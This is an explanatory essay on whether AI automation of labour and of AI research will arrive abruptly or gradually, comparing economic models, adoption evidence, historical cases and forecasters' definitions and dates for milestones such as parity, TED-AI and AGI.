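Whether a surge in output looks like a jump depends partly on how often someone measures it, whereas a true jump would stay the same size however short the interval. Suppose output has grown by 2% a year for decades and then doubles within a year. Annual figures would show 35 years of progress at the old rate in that one year, which counts as a discontinuity of 34 years. Monthly figures would show output growing by about 6% a month, which is less than three years of progress at the old rate.

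By this test, three changes are steep curves: the rise in output as automation approaches 100%, Davidson's three-year takeoff, and the fall in wages that Korinek and Suh find when the number of machines is fixed. People living through any of these might reasonably call it sudden, but monthly figures would show it developing.

The models produce true jumps in a few cases. Wages drop at once when machines learn the last task, if investors can add machines instantly. Machine use jumps if employers have to automate several tasks together. Output jumps if machines learn the last task when there are already more machines than the other tasks can use.

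Korinek and Suh's threshold gives the machine capacity needed for a jump in output. If people do the last half of the tasks, automating that half raises output only if machines can do more work than all the people together. If people do only the last 1%, machines must be able to do more than 99 times as much work as all the people, because otherwise the other 99% of tasks already occupies them fully. If machines can do 999 times as much and the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating the last 1% all at once would raise output tenfold. To reach such a ratio, an economy would need an enormous stock of robots for physical work, but only enough computers to run the AI copies for cognitive work. A jump in output is therefore more plausible for cognitive work, though only for products whose production doesn't also have to wait for physical work.

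## Whether employers would replace whole jobs at once

Employers may take years to hand a job over to a machine that can do it, and the length of the delay affects whether the change is sudden. Suppose AI can do bookkeeping from 2026, claims handling from 2028 and contract review from 2030. If employers always take eight years to adapt, they switch in 2034, 2036 and 2038. If later systems are easier to use, and the delay shrinks to six years for claims handling and four for contract review, they make all three switches in 2034. Employment in all three fields then falls at once, even though AI's ability rises at the same steady pace as in the first case.

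### The drop-in remote worker

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a shrinking delay of this kind in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI companies were on course to build a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027. This agent would join a company like a new employee, message colleagues, use their software and work independently for weeks to finish a project.

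Weaker systems require what Aschenbrenner calls "schlep": firms have to change their workflows and build infrastructure before they get much value from the AI. A drop-in worker would need far less of this, because firms already know how to employ remote workers. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that AI companies will finish the drop-in worker before most firms have finished integrating the weaker systems. Much of the value of those systems would still be unused, so the economic value of AI would jump. He compares this to a sonic boom, though he says only that the jump "could be somewhat discontinuous".

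Some firms might deliberately skip the weaker systems. Suppose a firm would need 18 months and $1 million to integrate today's AI, which would then save it $1 million a year. If a drop-in worker will make that AI obsolete in two years, the firm would save only $500,000, less than the integration cost, so it should wait. If the drop-in worker is five years away, the firm would save $3.5 million, and waiting is a mistake. Skipping therefore makes sense only for managers who expect the drop-in worker soon. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on such managers, because firms that are merely slow to adopt the weaker systems would miss the same savings.

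A large firm could make the change very quickly because AI workers can be copied. Each new employee has to learn how the company works, whereas a firm could teach one AI worker and then run a thousand copies of it. But the term "drop-in" probably exaggerates how quickly a firm would rely on them. Managers don't let a new employee approve large payments in the first week, and they have more reason to be careful with an AI whose mistakes would recur in every copy.

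### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, took the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, and Narayanan wrote in his slides on the essay that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes four stages from a new ability to its effects. Developers create the ability, then build products that use it. People then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage is the least predictable, because it often requires many parties to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

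The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but they may hardly use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In a survey, a majority of American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Doctors are liable for malpractice and subject to professional codes, and a better model doesn't remove those constraints. These figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of how slowly people change their habits than of current use.

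Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the jump argument in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), writing in the subtitle that no "capability threshold" will lead to sudden impacts. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published in Asterisk, Narayanan said that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that it will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations. If he is right, developers can't finish the drop-in worker before they sell it, because it would have to learn much of the job while working for customers.

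Cotra asked what would happen if AI became better at transferring what it learns from fields where data are easy to collect to fields where data are hard to collect. People do something similar when they start a job at an unfamiliar company. An AI that could do this as well as people do would remove most of the speed limit Narayanan describes, though not the legal barriers. This part of the dispute is therefore about what AI will be able to do, although both sides present it as being about how firms adopt technology.

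Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation or social choices could easily slow AI's spread in medicine and law. He thinks progress would continue anyway, because automated AI researchers could solve the remaining obstacles to automating everything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. A licensing board, for instance, doesn't have to change its rules when a model improves. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

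A forum critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that gradual effects at first don't make AI continuous with past technologies. Aschenbrenner also expects firms to make poor use of AI until the drop-in worker arrives, so slow adoption before then is consistent with both his view and the view that AI is a normal technology. According to a comment on another forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it was still far from a drop-in worker.

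### Why the last errors are the most expensive

Even without legal or organisational barriers, an employer may keep people for part of the work because this is cheaper. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that chooses how accurate its AI should be. Its total cost is

Cost = W × [(1 − δ) + δ × (1 − r)] + κ

W is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, and δ is the share of the task that AI could in principle do. The AI takes over a fraction r of that share and costs κ. A more accurate AI takes over more work, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. The firm should stop improving the AI when the next gain would cost more than it saves in wages.

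Li and colleagues measure r by how much uncertainty the AI removes. Identifying one of 500 equally likely animal species, for example, takes about nine yes-or-no questions. If an AI narrows the list to eight species, three questions remain, so it has done about two-thirds of the work. This may overstate the saving, because a biologist with a shortlist still has to look at the animal.

To estimate the cost of accuracy, the team trained image-recognition models under 80 combinations of settings. In their fitted model, a small system automates 80.4% of the human work on a task with two possible answers. A system trained with four times as much data and a hundred times as much computation automates 91.1%, which cuts the remaining human work by only about half. On a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase raises the AI's share from 35.1% to 75.1%. Complex tasks therefore gain more from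 the extra spending, but people still do a quarter of the work.

The cost of mistakes also affects the choice. Suppose an insurer settles 100,000 small claims a year, at a cost of $10 for each one a person settles. A machine can settle the clear claims and pass the doubtful ones to a person. A machine that passes on 10% of claims costs $100,000 a year, and halving that share doubles its cost. If the insurer keeps any claims staff, it also pays $40,000 a year for a supervisor and an office. If it keeps none, the machine has to guess on the doubtful claims, and each guess costs an average of $40 in wrong payments and complaints.

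At these prices the firm does best with a machine that passes 10% of claims to people. The machine and the human work on those 10,000 claims cost $100,000 each, and the supervisor and office bring the total to $240,000. Using only people would cost $1,040,000. A machine that passed on 5% would save $50,000 of human work but cost $100,000 more. The table shows what happens as AI becomes cheaper, if the firm chooses the best machine for each arrangement.

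| Price of AI | Claims passed to people, if staff stay | Total cost with staff | Total cost without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | 10% | $240,000 | $400,000 |
| One quarter | 5% | $140,000 | $200,000 |
| One twenty-fifth | 2% | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| One hundredth | 1% | $60,000 | $40,000 |

The human share falls gradually from 10% to 2% as AI gets cheaper. Once AI costs less than a twenty-fifth of its starting price, the firm saves money by dismissing the remaining staff, and the human share drops to zero in one step. If the supervisor and office cost $200,000 instead of $40,000, the share would drop straight from 10% to zero at the starting price. If each guess cost $4,000, as it might in medicine, AI would have to become about 9,000 times cheaper before the firm dismissed its last staff, who by then would be handling only about one case in a thousand.

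For this insurer, the largest sudden change comes when it first buys the machine, because people go from settling all the claims to settling a tenth of them. Smaller insurers would buy later, because at the starting price a machine pays for itself only in firms with more than 4,000 claims a year. At a quarter of that price, the minimum is 1,000. Each firm could therefore switch abruptly while the industry changed gradually.

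### When firms share one system

Firms would switch at closer to the same time if one supplier sold them all the same system than if each firm built its own. Li and colleagues compare these two situations for 420 visual tasks in the US economy, such as inspecting luggage or vehicles. They base the required accuracy on a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the occupations.

If each firm has to develop its own system, firms automate only 10.8% of the visual work, measured by the wages paid for it, with 8.4% coming from partial automation and 2.4% from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, because only very large firms save enough in wages to cover the development cost. If one supplier serves the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8% of the visual work and partial automation for 3.8%.

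Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome even in the long run. Their results support this for firms that build their own systems, but much less for firms that share one. AI companies already sell language models to many customers at once, so the shared case is probably more relevant to cognitive work. If a supplier started selling a good enough service, thousands of firms could have a reason to go from no automation to nearly full automation at about the same time.

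A supplier can spread the cost of a general ability over all its customers, but not the cost of learning one company's exceptions and habits. If most of the cost lies in that learning, as Narayanan's argument suggests, each firm is closer to the first situation. "Full" automation in the study also covers only the visual part of a task. Even with one system for the whole economy, AI would take over work that accounts for less than 4% of US labour compensation.

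### The telephone operators

Telephone companies once employed operators to connect calls by hand. Inventors had built automatic switches by the 1890s, but AT&T, which ran most of the US network, adopted them slowly. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that the company mechanised over half of the network between 1920 and 1940. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, also by Feigenbaum and Gross, reports that the whole process took nearly a century.

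Most of the operators' work at an exchange could disappear in a day, because AT&T installed the new equipment and then moved the exchange's subscribers over to it, often overnight. Cities switched in different years, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare those that had switched with those that had not.

They give two reasons for the long delay. The first is that operators were connected with nearly every other part of AT&T's business, so the company had to adapt the business and the new technology to each other before automation could begin. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because even a narrow task was hard to automate when so much else depended on it. The second is that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the equipment improved or the markets grew. This works like the size threshold in the insurance example.

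But the telephone operators are a poor test of the drop-in argument, because AT&T's machines replaced the switchboard as well as the person sitting at it. A drop-in worker would have been a machine that used the existing switchboard and spoke to callers, and nobody could build one. The history is good evidence that integration can delay automation for decades, but it can't show how fast firms would adopt a machine that needed little integration.

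It also reports that although automation eliminated most operators' jobs, later groups of young women were as likely to have work as before, because clerical and service jobs grew. Women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working ten years later. An AI that could do all remote work would also threaten many of the clerical jobs that absorbed the next generation, so the same recovery might not follow.

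### Employment in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare employment across occupations by "exposure", meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, finds no general job loss across the economy. But in June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers.

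The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Reduced hiring shrinks a workforce slowly. If 15% of employees leave each year and the employer replaces none of them, the workforce takes more than four years to halve. A hiring freeze can feel sudden to graduates while hardly affecting people who already have jobs.

The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, which suggests that AI plays some part. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll data.

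Two other studies of graduates measure different things, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates in the most AI-exposed majors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed but earns less, and the Census Bureau attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu also averaged over all recent graduates, which would hide a problem limited to a few majors.

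Evidence on how firms use AI is less informative, especially for agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025, but that figure doesn't distinguish between asking a chatbot to improve an email and handing it a project. *Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published in October 2026, is more informative because it looks at firms that report intensive AI use. Total employment at those firms did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, but contract terminations had fallen too. So far, the firms that use AI most have not replaced their staff all at once.

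### What an abrupt switch would look like

An abrupt switch should show up in dismissals as well as hiring, and among experienced workers as well as young ones. An employer with a machine that can do the whole job has little reason to wait for people to leave. The payroll data show neither sign. The gap widened by four points in 11 months, which is fast for a labour market, but at that pace it would take about seven more years to reach 50%.

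Jobs that people can do from home should also be affected first, since a drop-in remote worker could take only those. But the 2025 payroll results held up when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out such jobs, so something other than a drop-in worker must explain at least part of the gap. Fairlie and Wu, however, found some evidence linking unemployment among recent graduates in 2026 to how much remote work their occupations allowed. If that link grew much stronger within a few months, it would support Aschenbrenner's view.

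A recession could be mistaken for sudden automation, because firms dismiss many people at once in recessions for other reasons. To rule this out, economists would have to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within the same industries, and check whether the lost jobs returned when demand recovered.

The most useful comparison would be between firms that have spent years integrating AI and firms that have barely started. When much better agents arrive, the unprepared firms should need years to catch up if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but only months if Aschenbrenner is right, because the new agents would need little of the preparation those firms skipped.

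## What counts as full automation in forecasts

Most forecasts of full automation estimate when machines could do all the work, leaving out employers' delays in adopting them. These estimates can differ by decades depending on how the question describes "all the work". In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before. Their forecasts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), show this effect.

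### Every task or every occupation

The survey used two end points. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents were told to ignore the advantages of simply being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

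The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks but not until 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two earlier rounds had a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the 50% point for occupations was 122 years away.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
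|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, but suggest several possibilities. The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks. The question about occupations, unlike the one about tasks, followed questions in which respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Some people may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to.

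Disruption seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since respondents would have to think a decades-long disruption was probable. The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has pictured a typical task. But all three rounds asked very similar questions, so repeating the survey could not show which explanation is right.

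Wording also had a large effect on forecasts of the same end point. Some respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

The dates forecast in 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had generally expected it to be slower.

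The percentage chosen as the threshold for full automation matters as much as the choice between tasks and occupations. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could automate. The median answer was 21.5% at the time and 60% in ten years. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. The rise from 90% to 99% would therefore take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%, which would not be a sudden jump to full automation. Setting the threshold at 99% instead of 90% would move the forecast date from 2043 to 2068.

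### The last person on the payroll

Another weakness of requiring 100% automation is that a firm may keep its last human worker simply because that person is cheap. Suppose a film studio that once employed 500 people on a film now uses AI for everything except the work of one editor. The studio makes one film a year, which earns $100 million. The editor costs $100,000 a year and makes small changes to the script that bring in an extra $150,000, so the studio gains a little by keeping the editor. When the editor retires, the studio becomes fully automated and loses 0.15% of its revenue.

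The law may also prevent work from counting as fully automated if the definition allows no human involvement. A country might require every company to have a human director long after software has taken over the decisions. A fleet of a million driverless cars with one remote supervisor wouldn't count either. A forecaster who waits for 100% automation might therefore be predicting when someone retires or company law changes, which could be years after software took over nearly all the work. This strict definition also makes progress seem sudden, because the classification doesn't change until the last person leaves.

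But the last person may be a bottleneck. If the studio's software could not produce a watchable film without the editor, losing the editor would cost the studio all its revenue instead of 0.15%. The studio would have the same number of employees in both cases, and machines might do the same share of the tasks, so telling the cases apart requires asking what would happen if the people left.

### Removing all the humans

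In April 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a new set of definitions in *Six milestones for AI automation*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence. The definitions use a measure of automation based on how much a sector's output would fall if all the humans in it stopped working. So far, output in every major sector would have fallen by 100%. Farm yields would probably drop by well over 90% without tractors and other machinery, but they would drop by 100% without people to run the machinery. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

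Cotra defines three milestones:

- **Adequacy:** removing the humans would reduce output by less than 100% for the first time. Machines can make some progress alone, however slowly.
- **Parity:** removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would increase output. Chess has reached this point if the aim is to win as many games as possible per dollar, since a human partner costs money and can only agree with the computer or make its moves worse.

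A hypothetical AI laboratory illustrates the milestones. Its researchers would make 100 units of progress a year without AI, and its AI improves every year.

| Year | People and AI together | AI alone | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 2 | 99% | 50% |
| 3 | 400 | 120 | 70% | 75% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 800 | 20% | 90% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,100 | None (5% gain) | 95% |

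The laboratory reaches adequacy in year 2, parity in year 3 and supremacy in year 5. At parity, it still makes more than three times as much progress with people as AI makes alone. Cotra had previously defined full automation of AI research as a loss of less than 25% when people are removed, which the laboratory reaches in year 4. She calls that threshold "pretty arbitrary".

How sudden the change seems depends on which column someone reads. If they ask each year whether the laboratory would be better off without people, the answer is "no" four times and then "yes". But the loss from removing people falls steeply, from 99% to 20%, between years 2 and 4, so the decline is well under way before the answer changes.

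### AI research and AI production

Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and AI production, two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI production includes chips, the factories and equipment that make them, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI.

In April 2026 she thought AI research had not reached adequacy. She expected that if teams of agents replaced all the human researchers, the agents would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She expected adequacy within the next couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. The last interval is short because companies at parity would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

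Cotra expects the resulting AI to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories, from far less data. The production milestones would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, her median dates were early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production.

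The production milestones are especially contentious because they require much physical work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thought it more likely than not that AI could sustain itself without people within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee's median was 50 years. Supremacy in AI research would not settle this disagreement, because producing AI could still depend on electricians, miners and chip engineers.

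Median dates can also make the intervals between milestones look longer than forecasters expect them to be. Suppose a first milestone is equally likely to take one, two or six years, and a second is equally likely to take one, two or six years more. The median for the first is two years. The second has nine equally likely totals, with a median of seven years. The medians are five years apart, though the median wait between the milestones is only two years.

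Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post, gives an example from his own forecasts. His median dates for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years. Subtracting one median date from the other would therefore give a wait twice as long as he expects in that case.

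Greenblatt also expects full automation of AI research to follow parity quickly if parity comes soon. He defines full automation as the point where firing everyone at a company would slow its AI research by only about 5%. He gives parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation about a 26% chance, so if parity arrives by then, the chance that full automation does too is about 87%.

### Why adequacy might pass unnoticed

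Nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. In the hypothetical laboratory, a full test in year 2 would mean giving up 198 of 200 units of progress to see whether AI could produce the other two. Cotra did not rule out that AI research had already reached adequacy by April 2026. She thought tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years. A test of a few weeks could not distinguish such slow progress from none.

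A company could run a cheaper test by giving a small group of agents their own computers and leaving them alone for several months to improve a small model. But the group might fail only because it was too small, or it might succeed at first by using ideas that human researchers had already published, then get stuck when those ran out.

Adequacy would also not show up in the laboratory's results. The people and AI together make 200 units of progress in year 2 whether AI alone could make two units or none. Even if AI suddenly became able to do research without people, output would not jump, because people would still be doing the parts that AI did badly.

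Parity is easier to estimate, because a company can ask its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI. OpenAI did this, and *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports the results. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. At parity, a company would give up all its researchers before it gave up AI. The answers suggest that OpenAI is well short of parity, although they understate what AI contributes because they compare the newest models with GPT-5.2, itself a capable model, rather than with no AI.

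### How AI research speeds up AI progress

AI research receives so much attention because automating it could speed up the automation of everything else. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of this effect at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR thought AI was probably the main reason for the speedup, but its published report leaves out the evidence for this.

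Cotra calculates how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress in effective compute comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better software. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and only software has sped up, software progress must have tripled for the total to double. If software progress grows with the square root of both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

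Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the required increase is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses the increase is now about tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up.

Tadepalli doubts that AI has sped researchers up this much. He calculates that if it made each of them seven times as fast, Anthropic would do better to fire 98% of its researchers than to give up its best models. OpenAI researchers' answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 10% to 12% faster. He suspects that Anthropic also greatly increased its computing power for experiments. Doubling the usual growth in that power would speed up overall progress by 24%, even if AI's contribution stayed the same. OpenAI's researchers may get less from AI than Anthropic's do, but their answers are still a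 good reason to be cautious about the 12-fold figure.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the forecast that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the forecast that progress will then keep accelerating until AI far surpasses people. People often combine the two. Acceleration depends on a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort and so produces better AI. Davidson sees METR's findings as strong evidence for the first forecast and moderate evidence for the second. Anthropic's progress has already doubled without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, but such a shortage could still slow it later.

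Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. If every doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, each takes three-quarters as long as the last. Starting from six months, the next doublings take 4.5 months and 3.4 months, and the infinite series fits into two years, although in practice something else would stop it first. If every doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, the next ones take nine months and 13.5 months, and progress slows. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from past data that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

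Even in the accelerating series, growth comes from doublings that get closer together, not from a jump. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a company whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Research would increase less abruptly than the 100,000-fold figure suggests if AI already did most of the work before it could replace the last researchers, as in year 4 of the invented laboratory.

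### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", uses a series of end points. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI that the leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. This definition is close to Cotra's parity, applied to coding.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places its next end point, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly where a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. People can still be useful at this point. If the world's best team could make 200 units of progress a year without AI, the invented laboratory would pass this point between years 3 and 4, when it would still lose a good deal of progress by dismissing its staff.

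The last end point, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. It comes closest to full automation of cognitive work, and the word "virtually" means an AI can meet the definition even if people are still better at a few tasks.

In November, all the contributors to the update expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's findings were their biggest reason for moving the dates forward.

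The forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't require AI progress to speed up further. A simple extrapolation of recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gives July or September 2027. The group's full model, which includes further acceleration from automation, gives a median of February 2027 when it matches METR's estimate. The earlier date is partly due to the full model usually starting from better research taste. But even the simple extrapolation assumes that the recent pace will continue, and METR attributes much of that pace to AI.

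The TED-AI forecast relies much more on AI improving itself, because it assumes that automated AI research will quickly produce AI that can do nearly everything else. If so, AI research is AI-complete in the sense that a solution to it can be reused to reach AGI. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence doesn't bear on this step. An AI could be excellent at AI research but still lack the data it needs to learn other kinds of work.

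ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much one assumption about this can matter. The model treats two research skills separately. One is judging whether the results of small experiments will hold at full scale, and the other is judging whether a measured improvement has any real value. If AI gets better at both equally fast, the model gives June 2027 for TED-AI. If it gets better at judging real value only a sixth as fast, the date is February 2029. Progress is fast but continuous in both cases.

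In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but expects TED-AI to follow quickly. He lists several other events that people may mean when they discuss timelines, such as the first large effects on the physical world, or the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### OpenAI's goal and Legg's two kinds of AGI

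OpenAI's date is a goal rather than a forecast. In September 2026 the company said it had achieved an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. When it announced the goals in October 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the automated researcher as a system that could carry out larger research projects on its own. Such a system would probably put AI research past adequacy, but it could do so while people still contributed most of the important ideas.

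Going from intern to researcher in 18 months would be fast, but it could happen without a jump. The share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help has been rising. OpenAI chose the date before the acceleration of 2026, so it can't have based the goal on those measurements, though it may have expected AI to help with the research.

Forecasts by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, cover far more than the automation of research. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do, and "full AGI" as one that covers the whole range of human thought, including the kind that produces new scientific theories and symphonies. In November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate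 of 65%.

Minimal AGI could leave much specialist work to humans. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. On that estimate, if minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Ability could rise gradually over that interval. The definitions would apply whether or not AI sped up its own development.

| End point | What AI must be able to do | Date | Speed implied | Reliance on AI speeding up AI research |
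|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do better alone than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | Fast and continuous | Moderate |
| TED-AI | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Very fast, but continuous | Heavy |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Carry out larger research projects alone | Goal of March 2028 | Fast and continuous | Not stated |
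| Minimal AGI | Do the cognitive tasks most people can do | 65% before 2028 | Full AGI 3–6 years later | Not stated |

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Ngo proposed replacing such end points with a continuous scale. On this scale, a system is a "one-hour AGI" if it beats most human experts who are given an hour per task, on most cognitive tasks. A one-year AGI would beat people at nearly everything. Ngo roughly guessed that this task length would grow tenfold every year and a half. At that pace, going from one working day to one working year, 250 times as long, would take about 3.6 years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that growth would accelerate as AI took over AI research, which would shorten the last steps most.

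Forecasts can seem to disagree more than they do when they refer to different events. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. When both estimated the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo put it at over 50% and Erdil at about 20%.
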